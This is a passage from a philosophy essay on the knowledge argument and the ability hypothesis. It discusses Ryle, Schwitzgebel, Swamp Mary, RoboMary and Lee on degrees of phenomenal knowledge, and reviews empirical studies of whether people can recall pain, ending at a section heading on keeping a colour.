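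The arithmetical side of the comparison is also complicated, because Ryle did not count knowing the tables as "knowing how". He describes two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one while thinking about what he is doing and the other by rote while thinking about cricket. Ryle denied that the second boy is working out the problem. He thought that children learn the tables by drill, as recruits learn to slope arms, and that they haven't learned them until they can "do them in their sleep", as people say. Shooting and map-reading need training, which develops a soldier's judgement, so that each attempt teaches him how to do the next one better. Ryle called what drill produces a habit and reserved "knowing how" for what training produces.

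By this standard, Mary's ability to recognise red looks more like a habit than like know-how. She does it without care or judgement, and the same way each time. Ms Scarlet, who improves with practice, and a chef who can predict how more salt would change a sauce have something closer to a skill in Ryle's sense. An ordinary person's knowledge of red has more in common with reciting the multiplication tables than with riding a bicycle, although some of the ability hypothesis's appeal comes from comparisons with bicycle riding and other things that people master by training.

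A brain injury can impair either the recall of stored answers or the ability to calculate while largely sparing the other. In 1982 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described a doctor who, after a haemorrhage on the left side of his brain, could no longer reliably retrieve the answers to simple sums, though he still understood the operations. Margarete Hittmair-Delazer and colleagues reported in 1994 on a man who had lost many of his table facts but worked the answers out from his general understanding of arithmetic. In 1997 Margarete Delazer and Thomas Benke described a patient who could still produce many answers from the tables but had lost the understanding of arithmetic needed to work out the others.

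These studies cover only a few individuals and concern numbers, not colours, but they do support the distinction between keeping an answer and being able to reach it. The third patient also shows that a person may give a correct answer with little understanding of it. If someone says "fifty-six" on cue but can't see what it has to do with seven rows of eight chairs, it is doubtful that she knows that 7 × 8 = 56. For the sentence to express knowledge, she must be able to use it in many other ways, such as counting chairs, spotting a wrong bill and correcting a child. Factual recall therefore takes more than producing the right sentence, contrary to what the first step of the argument from difference suggested.

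### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

If knowing even a product involves being able to do so many things, one might wonder whether believing something is just having the right dispositions. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that it is. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to say so when asked, to look there when one wants a beer, to offer one to a thirsty guest, and so on indefinitely. He calls the cluster of dispositions that people associate with a belief a dispositional stereotype. A person has the belief if she matches the stereotype well enough, and how well is enough depends on the context.

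Schwitzgebel differs from most earlier dispositionalists in giving conscious experience a central place. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes dispositions to say so silently to oneself and to feel surprise on finding none. He calls these dispositions phenomenal. The stereotype also includes dispositions he calls cognitive, such as the disposition to conclude that there is something in the fridge. A man who hides his beer from guests can still believe that it is there, because the dispositions take effect only if nothing special interferes.

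One can write a similar list for the belief that red looks a certain way. Someone with this belief will tend to picture that colour when she thinks of a ripe tomato, and to find it familiar when she sees it. She will be surprised by a blue tomato, send back the wrong tin of paint, and conclude that a new red car will clash with the garage. Lewis's abilities to imagine and recognise red belong on this list. If Schwitzgebel is right about belief, then Lewis and a defender of the factual view could agree about every one of Mary's dispositions. Lewis would say that these dispositions are abilities and not a belief, while Schwitzgebel's theory would count them as a belief.

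The two views still differ. The stereotype includes dispositions to draw conclusions and make judgements, which Lewis's three abilities don't obviously include. An animal might recognise red, and perhaps dream of it, but never conclude anything from it. Lewis could credit this animal with knowing what red is like, but Schwitzgebel would hesitate to say that it believes anything about red, because it matches the stereotype badly. Mary, an adult and an excellent scientist, matches the stereotype very well.

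Schwitzgebel's view also makes sense of people whose knowledge is failing. He thinks that in many cases it is not quite right to say either that someone believes something or that she doesn't. A child halfway through learning the tables may give 56 for 7 × 8 but hesitate over 8 × 7, and get both wrong when he is tired. There may be no definite answer to whether he believes that 7 × 8 = 56. Similarly, the man with the faded memory of durian has some of the relevant dispositions and lacks others, since he would recognize the smell but can't recall the taste. This is no more reason to deny that he once knew a fact about durian than the child's mistakes are reason to deny that there are facts about multiplication.

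Many philosophers reject this theory of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes a common alternative. When Kai reads that astronomers no longer classify Pluto as a planet, he may store a representation of that fact in memory and retrieve it when he needs it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend such a theory against Schwitzgebel's. They hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that such a relation counts as a belief because of how people acquire, store and change it. On their view, the dispositions on Schwitzgebel's list would be effects of the belief.

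The argument from difference relies on the fact that a stored sentence about Pluto is very unlike an image of red. But Moore (2023), who also rejects Schwitzgebel's theory, stresses in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that people store beliefs in diverse formats. The same information can often take more than one form. A traveller may remember the way to the station as a list of turnings or as something like a map, and either way she knows that the station is north of the river. With the list, she could tell you the route at once, but with the map, she may have to picture the streets first. If Mary's belief about red is in a sensory format, it is no surprise that she needs an image to bring it to mind, and that is no reason to think it isn't a belief.

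The comparison with the map is limited because the traveller could in principle turn her map into a list, but Mary can't turn her memory of red into a description. More importantly, not everything a brain stores is a belief, whatever its format. People store patterns of movement that let them keep their balance, and nobody considers these beliefs about balance. Lewis's imaginary machine kept its templates apart from the part that reasoned, so its templates would be only mechanisms.

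But people differ from the machine in this respect. Mary can compare the red she remembers with an orange she is looking at, decide that they would clash, and advise her friend to repaint the garage. She can also find that she remembered the red wrongly and change her mind. She can evidently reason with what she has stored, even if she sometimes needs an image to do so. Lewis could insist that what she has stored becomes a belief only when she forms the image. He would then have to say the same of a traveller who has to picture the streets before she can tell you where the station is, and most of us would say that the traveller knew where it was all along.

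## Abilities without the knowledge, and knowledge without the past experience

If knowing what red is like consists in having certain abilities, nobody could have the abilities and lack the knowledge. Conee proposed a counterexample. Martha has never seen cherry red, but she has seen burgundy and fire red, and she is very good at picturing the shade halfway between two others. Once she learns that cherry red is midway between those two, she can imagine it, but suppose she never does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Conee's view is that she doesn't know what it is like to see cherry red until she imagines it.

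Martha is like someone who could work out 17 × 24 but hasn't. On the factual view, neither knows the answer yet, because each has only a way to form the belief.

Raymont (1999), in *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument*, argues that Martha can already imagine cherry red, though a defender of the ability hypothesis might say she has only the ability to acquire that ability. A short man who must stand on a chair to touch a basketball net does lack a tall man's ability to reach it from the floor. But standing on the chair is only a preliminary step, whereas Martha is already imagining cherry red when she pictures the shade between burgundy and fire red. It also doesn't matter that other people imagine the shade by a different route, just as people can all wave goodbye though no two move their arms in quite the same way.

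Raymont seems right that Martha can imagine cherry red. But his opponent can grant this and say that knowing the shade takes a different ability, the ability to recall it without working it out from neighbouring shades. This difference affects what Martha can do. If a shop sent her a lipstick labelled "cherry red" that was slightly too purple, she might have to stop and picture the shade before she noticed, while someone who knew it would be surprised at once. This reply defends the ability hypothesis against the Martha example, but it means that knowing cherry red requires having stored something about that shade in particular. The old dispute then returns over whether what is stored is a belief or only a template.

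Conee thought Martha was a problem for Nemirow but not for Lewis, who had included remembering among the abilities. Martha can't remember an experience of cherry red, because she has never had one. Raymont replies that if Lewis requires all three abilities, nobody could know what a shade is like on first seeing it, since they would have no earlier experience to remember. If any one of the three is enough, Martha's ability to imagine the shade should give her the knowledge. Lewis left remembering off the list in a 1995 paper, and his example of the magician had already committed him to not requiring it. So he can't argue that Martha lacks the knowledge because she has no experience of the shade to remember.

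### Recognising a cube at first sight

Raymont has a separate argument about the ability to recognise an experience. In 1688 William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind, who could distinguish a cube from a sphere by touch, could tell which was which just by looking if he gained his sight. Locke thought not, and Leibniz later disagreed. If Leibniz was right, the man, whom Raymont calls Al, could already recognise the visual experience of a cube while he was blind, because he would have recognised it if he had had it. Yet he didn't know what it is like to see a cube, or to see anything.

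The evidence on whether Al would succeed is mixed. Raymont cites a man known as S.B., who had been blind since infancy and gained his sight late in life. He had learned capital letters at school by touching raised wooden blocks, and he could recognise them by sight without training. Another patient, Virgil, also recognised capitals but couldn't recognise a square or a circle, which Raymont admits is puzzling. Raymont relies more on an experiment that Andrew Meltzoff and Richard Borton published in 1979. They gave 29-day-old babies either a smooth dummy or one with rubber nubs to suck, without letting them see it. When the babies then saw both dummies, they tended to look longer at the one they had sucked. Babies of that age don't explore objects with their hands, so they had had little chance to learn how the look of a shape matches its feel. Raymont concludes that they recognised the shape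 directly, without inferring anything. Later research has not settled Molyneux's question.

In *The Ability Hypothesis*, Zakeri and Ghasemi (2016) accept for the sake of argument that Al would succeed, but deny that this counts against Lewis. They cite research suggesting that babies register shape in an "amodal" form, one that doesn't belong to any single sense. In one study, twelve-hour-old newborns matched what they saw to what they had felt in their mouths. On this view, when Al first sees a cube, he encounters a quality he has already felt with his fingers, and he can recognise it because he already knows what it is like.

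This can't be the whole answer. If seeing a cube and feeling one were alike in every quality, Al would have known what it is like to see a cube before he gained his sight. Zakeri and Ghasemi themselves report Meltzoff's suggestion that the babies looked longer because sight added features, such as colour, that they couldn't get from touch.

Lewis's defenders would do better to say that Al recognises less than Raymont supposes. He can tell that the thing in front of him is a cube, much as a reader of medical textbooks could tell that a spinning room meant labyrinthitis. But the way the cube looks wouldn't strike him as something he had met before, which Cath's account requires for recognising an experience. This reply is harder to apply to the babies, because they didn't work anything out. Still, their looking longer suggests at most that they found the shape familiar, rather than the way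 it looked.

Raymont argues that Jackson could have told his story about a scientist who had never seen shapes. But Raymont grants that nobody can feel red with their fingers, so his argument doesn't show that anyone could recognise red without knowing what it is like.

### Telling one experience from another

Nanay (2009), in *Imagining, Recognizing and Discriminating*, rejects the appeal to recognition for a different reason. Some people who went blind late in life can still visualise red and seem to know what it is like to see it. Nanay says they can't recognise red, because they can't see it. One might reply that they would recognise it if they saw it. Nanay answers that if such conditional abilities count, then we can all travel at the speed of light, and Mary could recognise red while still in her room, because she would recognise it if she had the skills she acquired later.

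That is too quick, because the blind woman lacks working eyes, while Mary lacks whatever seeing red leaves behind. If a surgeon stimulated both women's brains so that each had an experience of red, the blind woman would find it familiar and Mary would not.

Nanay proposes replacing Lewis's abilities with a single one. A person knows what an experience is like if she can distinguish having or imagining it from having or imagining any other experience. Either half of this ability is enough. The blind woman can tell imagining red from imagining blue, and Conee's Mary, who can't visualise anything, can tell seeing red from seeing blue. The proposal also accounts for Tye's rose. While Mary looks at red17, she could tell it from a sample of red15 placed beside it. A week later she couldn't, and by then she no longer knows what that exact shade is like.

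Nanay compares Martha to himself before a Swahili course. He can't speak Swahili, though he could learn. Similarly, he argues, Martha can't yet tell cherry red from a shade such as rubine red, and will be able to only after she has pictured cherry red and compared shades a good deal. This may be true of most people, but Martha is so skilled at placing one shade between two others that it isn't obvious she would need the practice.

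One of Nanay's own examples brings out a more general difficulty. A man with a superb palate takes his first sip of a Pinot Noir from Sonoma Valley. He can tell this taste from any other, but he doesn't yet know what Sonoma Pinot Noir tastes like. Nanay explains that the man can distinguish the wine in his glass, whereas the knowledge requires being able to distinguish any wine of that type from any wine that isn't. But to sort further bottles, the man has to compare each with a standard he has kept from earlier ones, which is very close to the recognition that Nanay wanted to do without. Similarly, Mary can see that two colours differ without having stored anything, but she must have stored something to tell which of them is red.

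### What Mary could already imagine

Kind argues in *Mary's Powers of Imagination* that Mary can imagine seeing red before she leaves her room, though nearly everyone else in this debate assumes she can't. A pregnant woman might imagine her baby with far less hair than he turns out to have, but she is still imagining him rather than some other child. What people imagine depends largely on what they mean to imagine, so they can imagine something even if they get it wrong. Mary could therefore imagine seeing red while still in her room, however badly, and she doesn't gain this ability when she leaves.

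Kind thinks the obvious repair, saying that Mary gains the ability to imagine red *correctly*, is harder to carry out than it looks. She objects that Nanay's version gives imagination no real role. It allows that Mary might form exactly the same images before and after her release, and gain only the ability to tell them apart from others. An image can also be correct without helping anyone to discriminate, just as a good drawing of a man may not let you pick him out from everyone who looks like him.

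Kind also thinks it is hard to decide how accurate an imagining must be to count as correct. The novelist Mark Haddon, who isn't autistic, wrote *The Curious Incident of the Dog in the Night-Time* in the voice of a boy who appears to be, and critics praised how well he had imagined the boy's mind. The animal scientist Temple Grandin designs livestock equipment by imagining what a cow would see and hear, and farms that use it report calmer animals. A strict standard would imply that Haddon and Grandin failed to imagine these experiences correctly, while a lenient one might imply that Mary could correctly imagine seeing color before her release. And if an image is correct when it matches what the person knows the experience to be like, the ability hypothesis explains that knowledge in terms of itself.

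Cath's measure of accuracy, the number of phenomenal properties an image shares with the experience, avoids circularity because it doesn't depend on what the person knows. Lewis could accept it provided the properties are physical. Haddon's imaginings may share many of these properties with the experience of a boy like his narrator, while Mary's images of red, made up of greys, share very few with seeing red. There will be no sharp line between sharing enough properties and sharing too few, but that is a problem only if there is a sharp line between knowing and not knowing what an experience is like.

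### Red without a past

Lewis's surgeon and magician are exceptions to the rule that the experience has to come first. Hume had described a more ordinary exception, a man who has seen every shade of blue but one. Hume thought the man could supply the missing shade from his own imagination. He is in Martha's position, except that he has imagined the missing shade.

Other cases involve no similar experiences at all. Alter's *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience* cites a 1966 case in which Peter Unger imagined scientists building a man cell for cell identical to someone who knows what seeing red is like. Dennett's version, which he credits to Gabriel Love, is Swamp Mary. Just before Mary's release, lightning happens to rearrange her brain into exactly the state it would have been in after she saw a red rose. She gains the lasting state that seeing a rose would have left behind, without hallucinating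 one.

Alter thinks that Swamp Mary knows what it is like to see red, because her condition closely resembles his own when he is neither seeing nor imagining red, and he knows what it is like then. If he is right, what a person knows at a given moment depends on the state she is in, not on how she came to be in it. Lewis can easily accept this, because Swamp Mary has all the abilities that matter. It is awkward for Grzankowski and Tye, who say that the knowledge must rest on a person's own acquaintance with red. They have to either deny that she knows or say that she is acquainted with a colour she has never seen.

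Other defenders of the factual view can say that Swamp Mary has a true belief about how red looks, but they may hesitate to call it knowledge because it is true only by luck. Alter replies that knowing what an experience is like may not require a causal link to the experience. He adds that his argument doesn't depend on the word "knowledge", so long as Swamp Mary's state is like the one Mary keeps after seeing a rose.

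Raymont draws the opposite conclusion from a similar case. If a perfect neurophysiologist produced in him every effect that seeing red would have had, he says, he could imagine red without ever having seen it, and so without knowing what it is like. He is assuming that knowing what red is like requires having seen it, which Lewis and Alter deny. Raymont's story about Ed is more persuasive. A brain scientist has made Ed able to experience aquamarine, which he has never seen. Ed then comes upon the colour while imagining different wallpapers. He could have imagined it before, but it seems right that he didn't know what it was like until he imagined it. Ed, however, found the colour by trying one after another, and couldn't have picked it out in advance. Swamp Mary can picture the colour of a rose whenever she wants to, so Ed's ignorance is no reason to think that she is ignorant too.

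### Losing the abilities for a while

Alter also describes someone who seems to have the knowledge without the abilities. John is like Mary in her room except that he has seen one colour, red. A brain injury then leaves him unable to imagine, recognise or remember it. As he recovers, he regains these abilities, although there is nothing red in his hospital room. Alter asks why John should regain the abilities that go with red, and not those that go with green, unless he knew what red was like all along. He adapts the argument from Noam Chomsky's example of a Spanish speaker who loses her language through brain damage (aphasia) and, when she recovers without lessons, speaks Spanish and not Chinese.

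Nemirow called this "a weird development", because knowledge of what an experience is like is supposed to be immediate, and John cannot access his. Alter answers that if the knowledge consists at least partly in having information, a brain can store the information while an injury blocks access to it. People do temporarily lose access to facts. For example, a man with a concussion may be unable to give his address in the morning but give it correctly in the evening without being told it.

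John certainly keeps something, but Lewis could call it a template and deny that it is knowledge. He could also use Alter's comparison of John to a glass packed in padding, which is still fragile even though it won't break if dropped. Alter argues that John likewise keeps a disposition to recognise red, which his injury prevents from showing, and therefore keeps a concept of red. But if John still has the disposition, Lewis can say that he still has the ability and can't use it until he is better. John would then not have the knowledge without the abilities.

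### Deducing what red is like and causing oneself to know it

Dennett thought cases like Swamp Mary's help undermine the knowledge argument. If people can know what red is like without seeing it, perhaps Mary could use her science to gain that knowledge too. His main example is RoboMary, a robot who knows everything that Mary knows but whose colour system is locked so that it registers only shades of grey. She looks at a tomato and records the state this puts her in, state A. She then builds a model of herself with the lock removed and calculates the state that the same tomato would have put her in, state B. Finally, she notes every difference between the two and adjusts herself until she is in state B. State B is what an experience of red would have caused, not an experience of red itself. According to Dennett, she now knows what it is like to see a red tomato, and Mary could in principle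 do the same.

Alter accepts that RoboMary ends up with the knowledge, but denies that this damages Jackson's argument. As Alter reads it, the argument depends on the claim that some truths about how experiences feel can't be deduced a priori (by reasoning alone) from the complete physical truth. The argument therefore allows that someone who has never seen red could know what it is like, as long as Mary couldn't work it out from her lessons alone.

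He illustrates the difference with two ways of learning that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. You might prove it from Euclid's axioms. Or a neuroscientist from the future might give you a device that puts your brain into the state of someone who knows it. The device works only if you first think about the axioms for a few seconds, so you use the axioms both times, but you deduce the answer only the first time. RoboMary uses her physical knowledge in the second way. She uses it to work out which changes to make to herself, and those changes give her the knowledge of what the experience is like.

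The trapezoid example suggests that the distinction between deduction and other ways of enlightening oneself is plausible and ordinary, although Dennett called it "improbable and extravagant". Alter adds that any version of RoboMary will face the same dilemma. If the state she puts herself in already contains information about how red feels, she hasn't deduced it. If it doesn't, it is hard to see how being in that state would help her deduce it.

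Pete Mandik offers a different argument, based on a prediction by the philosopher Paul Churchland. Churchland used a model of the visual system to predict that people could tire certain cells and then see afterimages in colours that no surface has, such as a yellow as dark as black. Mandik argues that someone who knows the theory will be less surprised by these colours than someone who doesn't. That may be true, but in Alter's view Mandik gives no reason to think that anyone could deduce from the theory how the colours look.

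Alter constructs a better argument from Swamp Mary in order to answer it. Swamp Mary's knowledge exists only as a lasting state of her brain. It doesn't feel like anything to be in that state, and the lightning produced it simply by rearranging her cells. So Mary, watching on her black-and-white television, should be able to work out everything about that state, including what Swamp Mary knows. Swamp Mary knows just what Mary would know after seeing a rose and going back to her room. If physical facts are enough to work out that knowledge, they should also be enough to work out what Mary knows while she is looking at the rose.

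This argument starts from stored knowledge, which seems easier to explain physically than a vivid experience, but Alter replies that it is no easier. He says Mary could learn all about Swamp Mary's brain and still have no idea whether the knowledge stored there concerns the look of red or the look of green. It doesn't help her that this knowledge is a disposition, because his own knowledge of red is dispositional for most of the day, and nobody could deduce it more easily then than when he is looking at a tomato.

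This should convince someone who already thinks that Mary's lessons leave out a truth, but it would not convince Lewis. Mary can learn from her television that Swamp Mary would pick out ripe tomatoes, stop at red lights and be surprised by a blue rose. On Lewis's view, that is everything there is to know about what Swamp Mary has, and Mary lacks only the same abilities. Alter's reply assumes that the stored state also contains information about how red looks. So these cases show that the knowledge argument doesn't need the claim that only experience teaches what an experience is like, but they give a follower of Lewis no new reason to accept the argument.

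### Knowing roughly

Lee, in *Knowing What It's Like*, thinks that knowledge of what an experience is like ranges from very rough to exact. On this view, the yes-or-no question raised in all these cases, whether someone has the knowledge, is often the wrong one to ask. Lee compares three experts on colour who have read the same books. Professor Rainbow sees colours normally, Professor Gray sees only in black and white, and Professor Black has no eyes. When Gray tries to imagine seeing scarlet, he can tell it is more like seeing grey than like hearing a trumpet. He seems to have a better idea of what seeing scarlet is like than Black does, but a worse one than Rainbow.

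Lee measures how exact a person's concept of an experience is by the proportion of possibilities it rules out. Your concept of scarlet rules out that seeing scarlet is like feeling pain, but may not rule out that it is like seeing vermilion. A concept that rules out every possibility but one scores 1 and gives exact knowledge, while one that rules out none scores 0. Exactness is different from how specific the experience is, since you might know exactly what it is like to see red in general but only roughly what it is like to see scarlet.

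Lewis, who never tasted Vegemite, may have known that it tastes more like soy sauce than like milk. If so, in Lee's view, he knew very roughly what it is like to taste it. Lee has a good explanation of why it would still sound wrong to say that he knew what it is like. If you know only that a seminar is this afternoon, you know roughly when it starts, but you don't know when it starts. How exact your knowledge must be depends on the situation. A cadet at a strict military academy needs to know the time more precisely than someone going to an informal discussion.

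Lee's view removes most of the puzzle about Martha. Before she pictures anything, she knows that cherry red is darker than fire red and brighter than burgundy. That is much more than Lewis knew about Vegemite, so it isn't surprising that people hesitate over whether she knows what cherry red is like. Similarly, the woman who hasn't worked out 17 × 24 can see that the answer is around 400. Each has a rough answer and a way of getting an exact one. But even when knowledge comes in degrees, having the exact answer is still different from being able to get it. "Midway between burgundy and fire red" may fit only one shade, just as "17 × 24" fits only one number, but Martha still has to picture that shade.

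On Lee's view, people can know something of what an experience is like without ever having had it, so Hume's missing shade is not an exception. The view also makes Kind's problem about correctness much easier, because we can say that Haddon and Grandin imagined their subjects fairly accurately, and that Mary imagined red very inaccurately, without having to say where correct imagining begins. It also fits Tye's example of red17, in which exact knowledge becomes approximate.

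The cases of Swamp Mary, RoboMary and John raise different questions. Swamp Mary knows what red is like as exactly as someone who saw a rose yesterday, and the dispute is about whether it matters that she didn't see one. The question about RoboMary is whether she deduced what she knows, and the question about John is whether he kept his knowledge while he couldn't use it. Lee's view also doesn't give Jackson's opponents a reply. Even if Mary has a rough idea in her room of what seeing red is like, she has a much more exact one after she sees the tomato, and they still have to explain what she has gained.

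## What people keep of a past experience: the evidence

At forty, the woman who broke her arm at nine still knows that the pain was sharp, that it got worse when anyone touched the arm, and that she had never had a worse pain. Barbara Montero would say that the woman remembers these facts but not what the pain felt like. In a passage that Cath quotes from her 2020 paper, Montero writes that she can remember that her labour pains hurt but not what they felt like. She thinks the same is true of pain in general, and perhaps of hunger, heat and cold. People can picture red with their eyes shut, but on her view they cannot bring back the feeling of a toothache.

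If Montero is right, people know what a pain is like only while they feel it, just as they know what it is like to see Tye's exact shade only while they are looking at the rose. Her view combines a claim about memory, that nobody can call a pain back to mind, with a claim about knowledge, that someone who can only recognise an experience doesn't know what it is like.

Cath objects to the claim about knowledge. It would be odd to say that a woman who has just had lunch has no idea what hunger is like, even if she can't call up the feeling. He says a clear case of knowledge that ends with the experience would be somebody who loses all three of Lewis's abilities. That seems right, so pain is a doubtful example even if Montero is right about memory.

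### Whether anyone can call back a pain

Psychologists usually distinguish semantic memory, for facts, from episodic memory, for events one has lived through. Montero holds that recalling the look of red takes a third kind, which she calls qualitative memory, and that people lack it for pain. Coninx (2020), in *Pain, Amnesia, and Qualitative Memory*, doubts that we need the extra category. She imagines a man who skidded on an icy road. He can relive the frost glittering, the car sliding and the sound of his elbow breaking. He also knows that his arm hurt badly, but he can't bring the pain back. Montero would say that he has episodic memory of the pain without qualitative memory of it. Coninx suggests that he may instead have a gap in his episodic memory where the pain should be. De Brigard (2020), in *Do we need another kind of memory?*, also thinks that episodic memory is enough. The man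 can't bring the pain back on either account, so the dispute matters more for how we classify memories than for what he knows.

It matters more what he is supposed to be missing. Montero means a basic "ouch" that all pains share, not how strong a pain was, where it was, whether it was stabbing or dull, or how unpleasant it was. Coninx, Ling and McCarroll (2026) point out in *The Heterogeneity of Pain Memory and Pain Amnesia* that this sets a very high standard. Someone who vividly relived the stabbing and the awfulness of a pain would still count as having forgotten it if the "ouch" didn't come back, and philosophers disagree about whether there is any such quality. The standard is also a poor fit for the woman with the broken arm. A broken arm doesn't feel like a toothache, and a quality common to both can't be what she knows about one and not the other.

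Coninx also doubts that pain differs as sharply from the other senses as Montero says. She can't conjure up the smell of fish or the taste of cheesecake without a prompt, but imagining an itch is enough to make her feel one. Some studies suggest that women can vividly recall the pain of labour while watching a recording of it. Coninx concludes that feelings may differ only in how easily people can call them up and how strong a prompt is needed. In their later article, Coninx and colleagues add that people may vary in this ability as they do in visual imagery. Some may be better at bringing back where and how a pain hurt, and others at bringing back how bad it was.

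They also distinguish three ways of remembering a pain. A person may know facts about it, relive it, or behave differently because of it, as when a child who has burnt her hand avoids the hotplate. One can happen without the others. But avoiding hotplates probably doesn't by itself amount to knowing what a burn is like. It requires no belief about the feeling and none of Lewis's abilities, and very simple animals learn to avoid what has hurt them.

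In a July conference talk, Koo (2026) defended Montero against Coninx and De Brigard. He accepts that recollection can produce a painful sensation but says that this is a new pain caused by recollecting, not the old one retrieved. That is true, but it doesn't distinguish pain from other experiences. When Mary pictures red, she also has a new image, and nobody thinks she has retrieved the experience she had when she saw the tomato. On Cath's account of imagining, the new state only has to share some of the old one's phenomenal properties. Koo does point to a real difference, which is that a sensation that hurts is a pain, whereas picturing red isn't seeing it. This may partly explain why people are so bad at calling up pains, or so unwilling to try.

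### Ratings and words

Most of the experiments rely on what people say about a pain afterwards. Terry (2006), in *Memory for Pain*, had 97 people put a hand in painfully cold water. With the hand still in the water, they chose words for the pain from the grouped lists in a standard questionnaire, and straight afterwards they rated its strength from 0 to 100. They also tasted an unusual vegetable drink and described it using a list of 57 words. Two weeks later they repeated the ratings and descriptions from memory.

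Their average rating of the pain was 52.7 on both occasions, and those who gave higher ratings the first time generally did so again. They were less consistent in their choice of words. Terry measured this with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when two sets of choices agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.45 for individual pain words and 0.56 for taste words, but the figure for pain rose to 0.61 when she counted two words from the same group as agreeing. So someone might forget which of several similar words she had used but remember the general type of pain. Terry concluded that people remember pain and other sensory experiences in broadly similar ways. Her comparison is rough because the lists of words for pain and taste differed, but it gives no evidence that people remember pain differently.

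Terry, Brodie and Niven also asked how the words came to mind. For each word, participants said whether they consciously remembered the sensation, remembered choosing the word, or just knew that it applied. *Exploring the phenomenology of memory for pain* (2007) reports that almost three quarters of the pain words reflected sensations that people said they clearly remembered. The proportion for taste was about the same.

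This counts against the idea that people keep only bare facts about a pain, but Montero thinks researchers have trouble conveying to participants which kind of memory they are asking about. A participant may consciously remember his hand aching in the water, and sincerely say that he remembers the sensation, without feeling any of the ache again. The procedure doesn't distinguish him from someone who does feel a trace of it.

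In *Memory for pain?* (Terry, Niven and colleagues, 2008), patients described their pain after an operation on their veins, and again four to six weeks later. People who had never had the operation read a leaflet about it and guessed what the pain would be like. They thought it would be more severe than the patients found it, but the words they chose were similar in many ways to the patients'. A patient who had forgotten how the pain felt could therefore still describe it well from general knowledge. In Cath's terms, the readers had at best bronze or silver knowledge, which is hard to distinguish from gold using a questionnaire.

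For the same reason, mistakes in describing a feeling don't prove that someone has forgotten it. In a 2000 study of labour pain, Terry and Gijsbers found that women's later reports of its intensity were fairly consistent but that the adjectives they chose varied a lot. Montero took this to suggest that they couldn't remember the pain's basic quality. Coninx replies that the adjectives described particular aspects of how the pain felt, how unpleasant it was and how the women assessed it overall, all of which Montero had set aside. A woman might also remember a pain well but be unsure whether to call it "cramping" or "gripping".

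Even ratings of intensity are less reliable outside the laboratory. Daoust, Sirois and colleagues (2017), in *Painful Memories*, asked older patients three months after an emergency department visit how bad their pain had been. Only 37.1 per cent recalled its intensity reliably, while 44.4 per cent remembered it as worse than they had said at the time and 18.5 per cent as milder. Forner-Álvarez and Cuenca-Martínez (2026), in *Pain memory in clinical practice*, report that some studies find memories of pain accurate, while others find that people overestimate or underestimate past pain. They add that it is still unclear how best to assess memory for pain.

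Errors like these partly fit the factual view, since a patient who remembers her pain as worse than it was seems to believe something false about it. But her error is about how strong the pain was, which is only part of what it was like, and she could make that error just by misremembering a pain rating she gave a nurse.

Terry's participants also predicted their pain badly, which bears on Lewis's early claim that someone who knows what an experience is like can predict how she would react to it. Before they put their hands in the water, Terry told them how cold it was and reminded them of everyday occasions when their hands had been cold. Their predictions averaged 29.6, a little over half the pain they later reported. Nearly all of them must have had painfully cold hands before. Terry suggests that over the years people come to remember such pains as milder than they were. Alternatively,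 the participants may have remembered cold hands well enough but failed to see how much worse the water would be. On either explanation, having had an experience and being able to recognise it doesn't guarantee a good prediction.

Forner-Álvarez and Cuenca-Martínez describe a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues in which people also chose badly. Participants kept a hand in water at 14°C for sixty seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for thirty more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful. Most of them later chose to repeat the longer trial, though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. They remembered each trial mainly by its worst moment and its last ones. Choosing whether to repeat an experience is one of the main uses of knowing what it is like, and these people had been through both trials. They may have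 known quite well how cold water feels and still misjudged the longer trial as a whole, so their choice doesn't show that they had forgotten the feeling.

The same commentary reports a study in which 110 children aged eight to twelve did a painful task, said two weeks later how much it had hurt, and did the task again a month after the first attempt. Their memories of the pain predicted their later pain ratings better than their original ratings did, so whatever they had stored seems to have had its own effect. A defender of the factual view can say they stored a belief about how much the task hurt, while a follower of Lewis can say they stored a trace that also changed how they felt the next time.

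### Seconds after the pain

If people can bring back the feeling of a pain, we would expect them to do it best just after the pain stops. In *An fMRI Study Exploring the Overlap and Differences between Neural Representations*, Fairhurst, Fairhurst and colleagues (2012) applied six seconds of heat to the left hands of fifteen volunteers in a brain scanner. The heat was warm, slightly painful or very painful. Eleven seconds after it ended, the volunteers had to recall it, try to simulate the sensation, and then rate the intensity of what they imagined. After the very painful heat, they rated the imagined sensation 4.49 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.29 for the heat itself. After the slightly painful heat, the ratings were 2.52 and 2.2. The on-screen instructions were the same for both levels of pain, so the volunteers must have remembered which one they had just felt.

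All fifteen participants said they could recall the heat when asked. Many of the same brain regions were active during real and recalled pain. When the researchers compared the two directly, only one region was more active during real pain, the posterior insula on the side of the brain opposite the heated hand. But more regions differed when they first subtracted the response to warmth.

This is the best evidence here against the view that nobody can recall the feeling of a pain, but it isn't conclusive. A volunteer who remembered only that the last stimulus was strong could have given a high rating without feeling anything. Many of the shared regions are also active when people attend to something or hold it in mind. And being able to recall a pain after eleven seconds doesn't show that the woman with the broken arm can do so after thirty-one years. The researchers chose a short gap because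 they thought a fuller memory trace would still be available.

In *Short‐Term Nociceptive Memory*, Frot, Perchet and colleagues (2026) tested what people retain over a similar period without asking them to imagine anything. Twenty-five people received two brief electric pulses to the thumb, 3 to 18 seconds apart, and said whether the second was stronger, weaker or the same. They were right 57 per cent of the time with painful pulses and 69 per cent with painless ones, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

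Much of that difference in accuracy seems to come from perception rather than memory. The strong and weak painful pulses felt less different from each other than the strong and weak painless ones did, and once the researchers allowed for this, the difference in accuracy was no longer statistically significant. Accuracy also didn't fall significantly faster for pain as the interval grew. Pain did produce a distinctive mistake, though. After a strong painful pulse, people were especially likely to judge the next one too strong, which they didn't do when they simply rated each pulse as it came.

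So people keep enough of a pain over a few seconds to compare it with another one. This is a modest form of recognition and fits the retention hypothesis well. But it doesn't show whether they kept the first pain as an image, as a belief about its strength or only as a readiness to find the second one stronger.

### Keeping a colour

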